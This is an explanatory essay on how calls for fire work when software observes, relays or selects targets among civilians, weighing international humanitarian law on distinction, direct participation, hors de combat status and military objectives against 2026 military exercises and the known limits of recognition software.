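# Contextual judgement in calling for fire with autonomous weapons among civilians and civilian infrastructure

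## What a call for fire is and what changes when a machine makes it

A call for fire is an observer's request that a weapon located elsewhere strike a place or target the observer has identified. The weapon may be a mortar, an artillery piece, an aircraft or an armed drone. Its operators usually cannot see what they are about to hit, so they rely on someone who is closer to the target or watching it through a camera. Armies have worked this way for more than a century. In recent years, software has taken over some of the work of watching targets and relaying requests, and certain weapons find and strike targets without any request.

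In open desert, where only soldiers are present, a call for fire depends mostly on whether the observer has found an enemy and reported the right location. In a town, it also depends on who the people are, what the buildings are used for and what else is nearby. Suppose a drone circles over a town close to the fighting. Its camera shows a truck and several men beside a workshop, with a clinic 80 metres away. The men could be fighters loading ammunition or mechanics taking in a delivery. The workshop could repair army vehicles, private cars, or both. Nobody can tell from the picture alone, but requesting a strike on the truck means assuming an answer.

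### Who judges what

Public doctrine in Western armies divides a call for fire among four roles, though names and details vary. The observer watches the target area and makes the request. A fire direction team works out which weapon can fulfil the request. The approver, a commander or officer with the necessary authority, grants or refuses the request. The weapon crew fires. One person can hold two of these roles.

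Everyone later in the chain depends on the observer's description. The same picture could be reported as "a truck and five men by a workshop", which is what the camera shows, or as "an enemy supply truck and its crew", which is a conclusion. An officer who hears only the second cannot tell how much of it the observer inferred. The observer also chooses what else to mention, and if the report leaves out the clinic, the others may learn of it only from a map.

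Fire direction is mostly technical, but the choice of weapon largely determines how far blast and fragments travel, and so whether people in the clinic are at risk. The approver has authority and, ideally, information that the observer lacks, such as where friendly troops are, which sites are protected, or a report from the night before that families are sheltering in the workshop. The approver also decides whether the truck is worth striking, and can tell the observer to keep watching instead. The weapon crew normally sees the least of the scene, but it can stop when told to and query an order that looks wrong. Meanwhile the observer is still watching, and may be the only person able to notice an ambulance pulling up.

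The British Army's public account of its "digital targeting chain" reduces all this to three steps: soldiers sense a target, decide whether to strike it, and attack it. Much of the deciding happens before the second step. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a staged process that narrows a pool of candidates by applying one criterion after another. Over the town, a person or a machine ruled out the parked cars, then the trucks that looked civilian, and sent one truck on to the approver, who seldom sees the candidates that were ruled out.

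### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, software on the drone marks the truck and the men, labels them and sends the result to an officer, who approves or refuses the strike. Lawyers and officials usually class such software as a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends a targeting decision but does not itself apply force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data, and developers use them to recognise vehicles or weapons in live video and to rank courses of action. The paper distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The difference matters over the town because an officer given only the label "truck" still has to work out what the truck means, while one given a recommendation to attack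 it starts from a provisional judgement.

At the far end, one weapon finds and strikes its own target. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles while it searches, could do this over the town if its operator launched it to attack any military truck it found. It would be an autonomous weapon system under the most widely used definition, the US Department of Defense's, which covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that this includes weapons that a supervising operator could override.

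The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that sensors register heat, shape, movement or signals, and the weapon applies force based on a target profile, which is a general description of a kind of target. A profile may describe military trucks very well, but it contains nothing about the clinic or who the men are unless designers have added some further check.

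The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a munition that steers itself or locks on to a truck its operator has already picked out. US policy calls a weapon that engages only targets chosen by an operator "semi-autonomous". The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, and so does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used against incoming missiles and aircraft that entered service in 1980.

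Lundgren and Wood find this definition too broad to be of much use in debate, because it covers landmines and arguably even assault dogs. They also criticise the narrow alternative. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The broad definition is more useful for a strike near a clinic, because a weapon can hit the wrong truck without understanding anyone's intent.

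The arrangement in between, where a machine observes and other software passes the request on, is harder to classify. For example, a drone's software reports a truck, another program matches the report to an available mortar, and the mortar receives a request that no person wrote. If an officer must still approve the strike, this remains decision support with more of the steps automated. If no one has to approve it, the drone, the program and the mortar may together amount to an autonomous weapon system, even though none of them would be one alone.

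States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems in a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) characterised such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

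According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption how the group understood its wording. The chair said that a system should be judged by what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers meant it for. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers from a category within which the system chooses what to engage. "That truck" is a target a person has chosen, while "military trucks in this district" is a category, so a weapon sent to engage it stays within the characterisation. The chair's point about capability seems to imply that a linked chain able to fire without an approver could count as an autonomous weapon even on days when its users keep an approver in place, though the chair did not discuss networks of that kind.

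| Arrangement | What identifies the truck | Who or what settles on striking this truck | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine observes, a person approves | Software on the drone | The approver | Decision-support system |
| A machine observes, other software passes the request on | Software on the drone | The approver, if the chain still has one; otherwise the linked software | Decision support with an approver; arguably an autonomous weapon system without one |
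| One weapon finds and strikes its own target | The weapon's sensors and target profile | The weapon's software, within a category that a person set | Autonomous weapon system |

Sari gives two reasons for distinguishing decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon applies force, so the law on weapons governs it directly. It also has to rely on the sensors and processors it carries, which are far more limited than the computing power of a headquarters. The weapon may therefore have less information about the clinic than the systems at headquarters do.

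Someone has to find out the same things about the town in every case: whether the truck is serving the enemy now, whether the men are fighters, whether a strike would reach the clinic and who is inside, what losing the truck would do to the enemy, and whether anything has changed since the last look. An approver can put these questions to an observer and wait for answers. Where software relays the request and nobody approves it, the answers have to be in the data already, because no one is there to ask the questions. With the loitering munition there is, strictly speaking, no call for fire, and whoever launches it has to answer the questions in advance for every truck it might encounter.

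### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, turns those questions into duties. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but its core rules bind all states as customary law.

The rule of distinction, set out in Article 48, requires attacks to be directed only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. The words "at the time" matter because an object's status can change. An army's own tank is a military objective by nature, wherever it stands, but a civilian truck becomes one when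 fighters use it to haul ammunition and can stop being one the same afternoon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Its shape and heat would have been the same on both trips. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude any truck that was not an army vehicle to begin with.

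The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule applies even when the target is lawful, so if the truck does carry ammunition, the approver must still weigh the expected harm to the patients 80 metres away, any mechanic among the men, the clinic and the workshop against the military advantage of destroying one truck. The article gives no number for "excessive". Sari notes that the two rules apply in a fixed order, because until the attacker has verified that the truck is a military objective, there is no lawful advantage to weigh.

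Article 57 requires precautions in how an attack is conducted. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57(2)(a)(i)), a duty Sari describes as also part of customary law. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm (Article 57(2)(a)(ii)), and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)). Over the town, that could mean making another pass with the drone, using a smaller munition, waiting until the truck has driven clear of the clinic, or ordering a late stop to the attack. Sari and the ICRC disagree about how much of the verification an operator must finish before launching an autonomous weapon.

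These duties fall on people. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, but holds that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS likewise places the law's obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, and expressly not on machines. So in all three arrangements someone is accountable for the judgement about the clinic, but that person may not know enough to make it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator still has legal duties when the weapon attacks a truck they may never have seen.

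### What armies practised in 2026

Autonomous weapons already in service are mostly used in settings very unlike the workshop scene. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the notorious exception. The ICRC also sees the range of targets and situations widening, with loitering munitions as one example. The exercises that armies showed to reporters in 2026 mostly involved less autonomous systems, in which a machine observes or recommends and a person approves, and the armies advertised speed as the result.

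CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports on African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero of the US Army said that one decision there might have taken two or three hours five years earlier, but "We did it in three minutes." If his figures are right, that is 40 to 60 times faster. Staff in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Maven, a platform by the US firm Palantir that searches large amounts of battlefield data for patterns and helps commanders decide what to target. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

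The three minutes describe a single decision, and the two or three hours are an officer's estimate of how long it used to take, so the comparison is testimony more than measurement. CBS News gives no rate of wrong identifications and mentions no civilians on the desert range, real or simulated. Someone deciding about the truck in the town would need part of those minutes for questions that did not arise on the range. Leonguerrero also told CBS News that systems able to fire without a human in the loop already exist, but would not say whether anyone had used them in a real operation.

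During Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, machines served as the observers. The British Army's 4th Brigade used two Gereon ground robots, tracked vehicles made by the German company ARX Robotics, which detected targets and sent the data straight to Asgard, the army's digital targeting network. The UK Ministry of Defence describes Asgard as providing rapid targeting and decision support to personnel. A widely repeated claim, which Szondy (2026) put in the headline of *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, is that the robots made the cycle from detection through decision to response ten times faster. The figure is ARX's own. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026) attributes it to a company press release, and the Polish technology site Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała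 go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) points out that the company gave no method, no times before and after, and no account of what the artificial intelligence did.

That last gap matters more than the missing times. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether software only carried the robots' reports to an officer or also filtered and ranked them, so they can't judge how far the trial had moved towards the relay arrangement. A smaller trial in the 2025 edition of the exercise is easier to classify. *UGVs put to the test*, in the army's magazine Soldier, reports that a Gereon located an armoured vehicle and sent the data to battlegroup headquarters, and that a loitering munition then hit the vehicle. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* adds that the vehicle was an imitation and that the headquarters conducted the engagement. An armoured fighting vehicle is about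 as clear a military objective as a sensor can detect, and far clearer than a truck by a workshop. Neither LB.ua nor Chip.pl mentions civilians in the 2026 trial, though one of its robots watched a supply route, where an observer in a real war would see many trucks of unclear status.

South Korea's army demonstrated software in the fire direction role during its TIGER+ exercise at Yangpyeong. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* reports that 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types searched for simulated enemy positions. When a drone had identified one, an AI-based system recommended weapons, officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120-millimetre mortar fired. The article gives no times and mentions no civilians or civilian buildings among the targets. Because the system recommended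 which weapon to use, one like it could affect the clinic by changing the size of the blast, but it would not help determine whether the truck was a lawful target.

The US Army's Project Talon uses software at an earlier stage, to identify and recommend targets. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026) reports on its use in an artillery exercise at Fort Knox in March 2026. According to the army's account, a soldier always makes the final decision, but the account includes no figures on how often soldiers rejected a recommendation.

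Staffing may make that promise harder to keep. Each South Korean drone or robot still generally needs its own operator, but Major General Lee Kyung-jin, the army's policy chief, told reporters that the goal is for one person to run several. The officer who is asked about the truck and the clinic would then also have to judge pictures from other drones at the same time.

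## Telling fighters from civilians

Suppose a drone's camera shows five men beside a truck. Four are lifting a long crate over the tailgate, and the fifth is lying on his back beside a rear wheel. Recognition software can find the men and describe what they seem to be holding. But whether anyone may lawfully attack them depends mostly on facts the image doesn't show, such as which side they belong to, what they are trying to do and what they were doing ten minutes earlier.

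### From sensor data to a match

The camera produces a grid of numbers that record brightness or, in an infrared camera, heat. A man seen from high up may fill only a few dozen points of that grid. Detection software searches the grid for regions that probably contain an object and draws a box around each one. It then gives each box a class label from a list that its developers fixed during training. If the list includes "rifle" but not "exhaust pipe", the software may label a man carrying an exhaust pipe as a man with a rifle.

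Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.87 for "person with rifle" means that the image strongly resembles the training images with that label. Developers can test whether detections with that score are correct about 87 per cent of the time, but a good result holds only for conditions like those of the test. Even then, the score gives the chance that the person has a rifle, not the chance that he is a fighter.

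Finally, the software compares its results with a target profile. A profile for armed people might require a score of at least 0.8 for "person with rifle" in several successive frames, inside a set area. A match produces an alert in a decision-support system and triggers a strike in an autonomous weapon. Raising the required score reduces the number of unarmed people mistaken for gunmen but increases the number of gunmen missed, and lowering the score does the reverse. The fewer people in the town are armed, the larger the share of alerts that are false.

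The ICRC says an autonomous weapon's performance depends on four things. The target profile has to fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor has to detect the information specified in the profile, the software has to work reliably, and the strike has to land where intended. Engineers can improve the last three by testing. The first is a question of law, and a weapon that meets the other three conditions could still consistently hit people who are not lawful targets if its profile is badly chosen.

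### What trials have measured

The US Army has been testing such software, which it calls aided target recognition, on small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial by soldiers of the 1st Armored Division at Fort Irwin, California. According to Mathew Wilson, who leads the programme, the drone took off, flew to the area, searched it and sent back the targets it detected, all without further human action. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader, called it "a game changer", especially if soldiers could choose which detection to put forward for a strike.

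The army had not yet fielded the software, and the article comes from the public affairs office of the research centre that develops it. The article gives no detection rate or count of false alarms. Ward's praise is evidence that soldiers found the drone useful, but it gives little indication of how often the drone's labels were right.

In 2026 the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had adapted the software with an operational unit and was preparing a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The army trains its models on images from a range of environments with the aim of finding hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions, but this report has no accuracy figures either. To judge the software's use over a town, an outsider would need separate counts of misses and false alarms, for people as well as vehicles, in places that the training images did not cover.

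The best-known public figures come from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the algorithms of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven platform, managed about 60 per cent. In snow the algorithms fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to indicate the accuracy of software in use in late 2026, but the drop in snow still shows that a commander who relies on a single average can badly misjudge performance on a particular day.

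The software also becomes less accurate when a wall or a tailgate hides part of a person, because it has to label him from what remains visible. Fog, rain and snow reduce contrast, and on a hot afternoon a person may be barely warmer than the road, which makes him hard to distinguish with a thermal camera. In an unfamiliar place, the software may wrongly label clothes, tools and vehicles that were not in its training images, and do so with high confidence. Enemies also make these errors more likely on purpose. The ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in war than similar technology is in peacetime, partly because opponents will hack, spoof and deceive them.

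Recognising a tank is usually enough to establish its legal status, but the software could label everything about the men at the tailgate correctly and still not establish whether they are fighters or civilians.

### What the law asks about a person

Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, set out the legal categories in a 2019 policy note, *Targeting people*. In principle, attackers may target members of a state's armed forces and members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, whom attackers may not target "unless and for such time" as that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Medical personnel and chaplains are protected even though they belong to the armed forces.

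Direct participation has a more exact meaning than "helping the enemy". The ICRC's 2009 guidance on the subject, written by Nils Melzer, sets three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects.
- The act must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a joint operation that does.
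- The act must be designed to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

Under the guidance, a civilian who drives a truck of ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, because too many steps lie between the driving and any harm. The guidance does not bind states, and Article 36 notes continuing disagreement about what direct participation means and how much evidence is needed to lift a civilian's protection.

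A label such as "adult with long object" can therefore mislead in both directions. Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm does not make its holder a lawful target, even if the system adds data about his clothes, gestures, height and location. In a collapsing state, shopkeepers and farmers may carry rifles to protect themselves, while a person holding only a phone may be directing mortar fire. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of the phone, along with lookouts, people who carry supplies to combat units and people who lay improvised bombs. All of them may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and Nathan Wood, a philosopher who is otherwise fairly optimistic about machine recognition, concedes that they are hard to detect.

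Labels can also bring in assumptions about who looks dangerous. Article 36 points to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism but whose names the attackers do not know. Five mechanics working on a truck would fit such a pattern fairly well. Critics objected that the patterns relied on sex and race and so weakened protection for civilian men of military age.

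Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status. The ICRC says an attacker has to assess whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, given the conditions and restraints of the particular situation. Software that picks the likelier of two labels, "fighter" and "civilian", will label a man a fighter when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, though the law would require an attacker with that evidence to treat him as a civilian. A designer could add a third label, "unknown", and bar attacks on anyone who receives it, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence would justify a different label.

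Fighters are also protected from attack while they are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend themselves because wounds or sickness have left them unconscious or otherwise incapacitated. They keep this protection only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule applies when the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that a person is in one of these states. An attacker who overlooks obvious signs of surrender therefore breaks the rule, but Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was *hors de combat*.

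### One picture and four added facts

From the drone's picture alone, the approver has to treat all five men as civilians. Each row of the table adds one fact and replaces the row before it.

| Added fact | Status of the men | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The men are civilians loading mortar rounds, which they are about to drive to a mortar firing from the edge of town | The men who are loading may be attacked while they take part | Conduct: the delivery feeds directly into the firing |
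| The men are civilians who stole the rounds and mean to sell them for scrap | Protected | Intent: they are acting for gain and not for either side |
| The men are civilians who delivered rounds at dawn and have gone back to repairing cars, and the crate holds spare parts | Protected again | Timing: their participation has ended |
| The men are enemy soldiers in overalls, and a wound has left the one by the wheel unconscious | Four may be attacked and the fifth may not | Membership for the four, incapacity for the fifth |

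The cases in the first two rows could look identical on video. The ICRC similarly compares a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain with one who does it to help the other side. An intercepted phone call, an informant, or an observer who watched where the truck went last time might help tell the cases apart, but a sharper camera would not.

Longer observation would help with the third row. A drone that had followed the truck since dawn might have recorded the delivery and the return, and software is good at keeping such records over hours when a human observer might tire. But the record would show only that the truck went to the edge of town and came back. Someone would still have to judge whether the current work was a pause between deliveries or meant that they had ended.

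In the fourth row, the same posture can have several legal meanings. The man by the wheel may be a mechanic looking at an axle, a sleeping soldier or a soldier unconscious from a wound. Umbrello and Wood observe that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in fighting but not one asleep in his barracks. From above, the two could look identical. Infrared might show whether the man was still warm, and video might show that he had not moved for twenty minutes, but neither would show whether he was asleep or unconscious. If he is wounded and the others remain lawful targets, an attack aimed at them can still be lawful even if it hurts him, since the rule only forbids making him the object of attack.

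A picture often cannot show what a person intends, so one approach is to provoke a reaction. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explored this in Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme it set up in the late 2010s. URSA aimed to use drones, ground robots and fixed sensors, supervised by soldiers, to identify hostile people in cities before troops met them. In a scenario that DARPA published, a sensor detects someone leaving the usual footpaths and heading for a military base. One drone warns the person by loudspeaker, a second uses a flash-bang and gives a sterner warning, and a third shines an eye-safe laser dot at the person. When the person keeps walking, the system alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it did and how the person responded.

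The scenario shows what DARPA hoped for and is not a test result. A loudspeaker warning over the town might well produce useful evidence, since an attack would be much harder to justify if the men put down the crate and walked away with their hands visible. Failure to comply would prove less, because mechanics might run from an armed drone, freeze, or not understand the language of the warning, and a deaf man might carry on working. A system that counted these reactions as signs of hostility would risk mistaking frightened civilians for fighters.

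### Whether distinction requires human judgement

Critics of autonomous weapons argue from cases like these that machines may be able to recognise objects but cannot tell a fighter from a civilian, because that takes human-level judgement about behaviour in context and often an understanding of intent. They conclude that using a machine to choose human targets would breach the rule of distinction. Wood cites Elliot Winter's 2020 article on whether autonomous weapons are compatible with that rule as one of the works behind this objection. He also cites it for the point that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, which suggests that the dispute with Winter is more about judgement than about recognising objects.

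The first two rows of the table support the critics only in part. A person given only the same video could not tell the smugglers from the ammunition carriers either. But a person can notice that the answer is missing, think of who might know it, and decline to ask for a strike in the meantime. In his reply to the critics, Wood grants that recognising fighters among unidentified people outside combat is practically impossible for an autonomous weapon, but adds that the same is true for soldiers. In his view, distinction often requires both to hold fire until someone commits a violent act or otherwise clearly takes part in hostilities.

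Wood thinks machines could follow that rule in many cases, because they would mainly have to determine whether a person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects. Both are object recognition problems, though not easy ones. A weapon built on this rule would not fire on the men at the tailgate under any of the four added facts, provided it did not misidentify the crate as a weapon. That would protect the mechanics and the smugglers, but also the ammunition carriers, whom an officer with a reliable intercept could lawfully attack. In a town, then, the rule protects civilians by giving up much of what a call for fire is for. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but armies that want to stop the mortar may not accept it.

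Wood's more general reply is that the principle of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The law requires soldiers, rather than the weapon, to make that distinction, by knowing the weapon's weaknesses and using it only where they are acceptable. An autonomous weapon that confuses bulldozers with tanks might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a building site. Wood sees wide scope for such weapons in fighting between uniformed armies, especially against equipment.

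Wood tests this on a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work among many soldiers. An office building stands next door. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that would kill everyone inside the command centre, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians.

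Wood argues that the law permits and even requires the attacker to use the drone, because it would kill fewer civilians than a lawful bomb. He says it makes no difference that the drone would aim at the cleaner with the mop while the bomb would only catch her in the blast, because in both cases the commander directs the attack at the command centre. In his view, the drone executes a process that the commander started, so it is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense.

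This is hard to answer if one cares only about the number of deaths. The legal argument, however, depends on what counts as an attack. The ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, shooting the cleaner is an attack on a civilian that the commander expected, whereas on Wood's view her death is incidental to an attack on the building. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, and Article 36 reports that most commentators think a single attack can include several uses of force against several targets, which leaves room for Wood's reading.

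The argument is weaker in the town, whichever side is right. Wood's commander knows before launch that the building is a military objective, and so can weigh the drone's mistakes against a lawful target. Nobody has established anything comparable about the workshop. If an officer first verifies that the truck is carrying ammunition to the mortar, the truck can serve as that target, and a weapon aimed at it might be judged by how few bystanders it harms. But if a drone is sent to look for armed men around the workshop, the attack is based entirely on its uncertain classification of the men.

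### Why the ICRC objects to machines that target people

The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge at launch whether every strike it might make would be lawful, which is feasible only if a target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A warship will probably still be a warship an hour later, but a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds. The weapon's target profile is general and fixed before launch, while people move and behave in practically endless ways in war. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

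Suppose an officer learns at ten o'clock that the ammunition carriers are supplying the mortar, and launches a loitering munition with a target profile of men loading trucks on that street. At half past ten, the munition detects men loading a truck. They may be the carriers on a second run, the carriers back at their ordinary work, or the staff of the garage next door. An officer who had to approve the strike then could at least check whether the mortar was still firing.

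The argument is weaker where there are no civilians. Questions about direct participation rarely come up on a stretch of front that everyone but soldiers left months ago, and Wood would say that even a crude weapon may have a lawful use there. Article 36 worries about attempts to clear people out of an area so that the weapon can operate. Anyone who stays may then be expected to prove that they are not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. The mechanics would still be civilians if they stayed to guard their tools after the army announced an evacuation.

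Clearing civilians from an area does not protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded. According to the ICRC, some states, including France and Belgium, take a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may also look much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. The ICRC warns that using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It sees the danger as greatest with swarms, where one drone after another might strike soldiers who had already surrendered or been incapacitated.

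Wood considers this overstated. The law protects those who express surrender clearly, so neither a soldier nor a machine has to guess at hidden intentions. He says machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and that some existing systems do. He argues that the duty towards the wounded depends on what an attacker can reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is dying, while a pilot or an artillery crew usually cannot, yet the law still allows air strikes and artillery.

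That comparison works better for a long-range missile than for a small drone hovering ten metres above the truck. Wood accepts that a weapon's distance and sensors affect what it should recognise, and up close the man by the wheel and his blood might be plainly visible. If the camera records the blood but the software has no label for it, an army could hardly defend itself by saying that its weapon, like a howitzer, could not detect that he was bleeding, because the army chose to send a camera and have nobody watch the picture.

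Wood's earlier paper with the philosopher Steven Umbrello took a much broader view of who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Umbrello and Wood imagine a tank brigade that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no anti-tank weapons and no visible radio, so they cannot harm the tanks or call anyone who could. Umbrello and Wood hold that the Iraqis are arguably in the power of the tanks and hence *hors de combat*, although they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered. If foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the Iraqis can hurt someone and become lawful targets again. By the same reasoning, an armed Reaper drone on its way to another target would have to leave an isolated company of enemy fighters alone, but could attack them if it were protecting commandos on the ground.

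Most armies would find this hard to accept, since they try to strike enemies who cannot strike back. Umbrello and Wood raise the case of a military train far from the front, which everyone agrees is a lawful target, and concede that they have no direct answer to it. In his later article, Wood calls the broad reading "arguably incorrect" because an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, however hopeless his position.

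The enemy soldiers loading the truck would probably be lawful targets on either reading. They cannot harm the drone, but they are contributing to the fighting by loading rounds for a mortar that can kill people. If they were only changing a tyre, far from anyone they could hurt and with no way back to their unit, the earlier paper's reading would arguably protect them, but the later article's would not.

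The earlier paper's practical advice does not depend on its broad reading. Umbrello and Wood compare an army fighting its way into a city with the same army holding it afterwards, when control of districts may change from one day to the next and the army has many more people in its power. They conclude that no single set of criteria can work for every autonomous weapon, or even for one model throughout a battle, and that commanders must be able to change the criteria quickly. If the attackers took the district overnight and captured the men at the workshop, the men would still match a target profile loaded the previous evening.

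## Recognising protected buildings and infrastructure

Software that finds a bridge has established only that a bridge is there, but the bridge's legal protection depends on what it contributes to the fighting. This makes buildings and infrastructure harder to judge than they may seem, even though, unlike people, they stay in place and cannot surrender or pick up a rifle.

### The test for a military objective

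Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. An object that fails either part of this test is a civilian object.

The treaty's four routes to an effective contribution work like this:

- **Nature** covers things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, barracks and ammunition bunkers.
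- **Location** covers ground or structures whose position matters to the fighting, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing.
- **Purpose** means intended future use, as when an army has arranged to move its headquarters into a hotel next week.
- **Use** means present function. The hotel qualifies this way once the staff officers have moved in.

A camera can often identify objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers, though a barracks may look much like a boarding school. Judging an object's location requires a map and some idea of where each army is heading. Military use is visible when soldiers fire from a window but seldom when they meet in a back room. Purpose means intended future use, so an attacker usually learns of it from an intercepted message, a captured document or an informant. Merely suspecting that the enemy might someday use a hotel is not enough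 to make it a military objective.

The requirement of a definite advantage excludes some objects that look military. Recognition software would still classify an army fuel depot as a depot after the enemy had emptied and abandoned it, but destroying it would probably gain the attacker nothing.

The table applies the test to four objects in the town.

| Object | What the picture can show | A fact that could make it a military objective | A later fact that could reverse this |
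|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | The span and the traffic on it | The enemy's ammunition trucks have no other way to the front (location) | The enemy has withdrawn and no longer needs the crossing |
| Power substation | Transformers, and lines as far as the edge of the frame | It powers an air-defence radar that has no generator (use) | The radar has moved away |
| Fuel station | Pumps, tanks and the vehicles in the queue | The army fills its supply trucks there (use) | The army now has its own depot and only residents come |
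| Workshop | Vehicles outside and perhaps an open door | The army has booked it from Monday to repair armoured vehicles (purpose) | The army has cancelled the booking |

All four may serve both soldiers and civilians. People often call such objects "dual-use", but the treaty has no such category. If the substation powers both the radar and the clinic and passes the test, it is a military objective, and the clinic's dependence on it becomes part of the proportionality assessment. A program that sorted objects into "military" and "civilian" could label the substation correctly and still discard the fact that the clinic's patients depend on it.

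States also disagree about how directly an object must contribute to the fighting to be a lawful target. The United States accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, a view that supported its bombing of the Islamic State group's oil trade. Many other states and the ICRC require a closer link to military action. On the American view, a fuel station whose profits paid for the enemy's weapons might qualify even if no soldier ever refuelled there. Sensor data cannot settle this question, so whoever writes a target profile for fuel stations has to choose between the two views.

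### Hospitals, water supplies, dams and nuclear power stations

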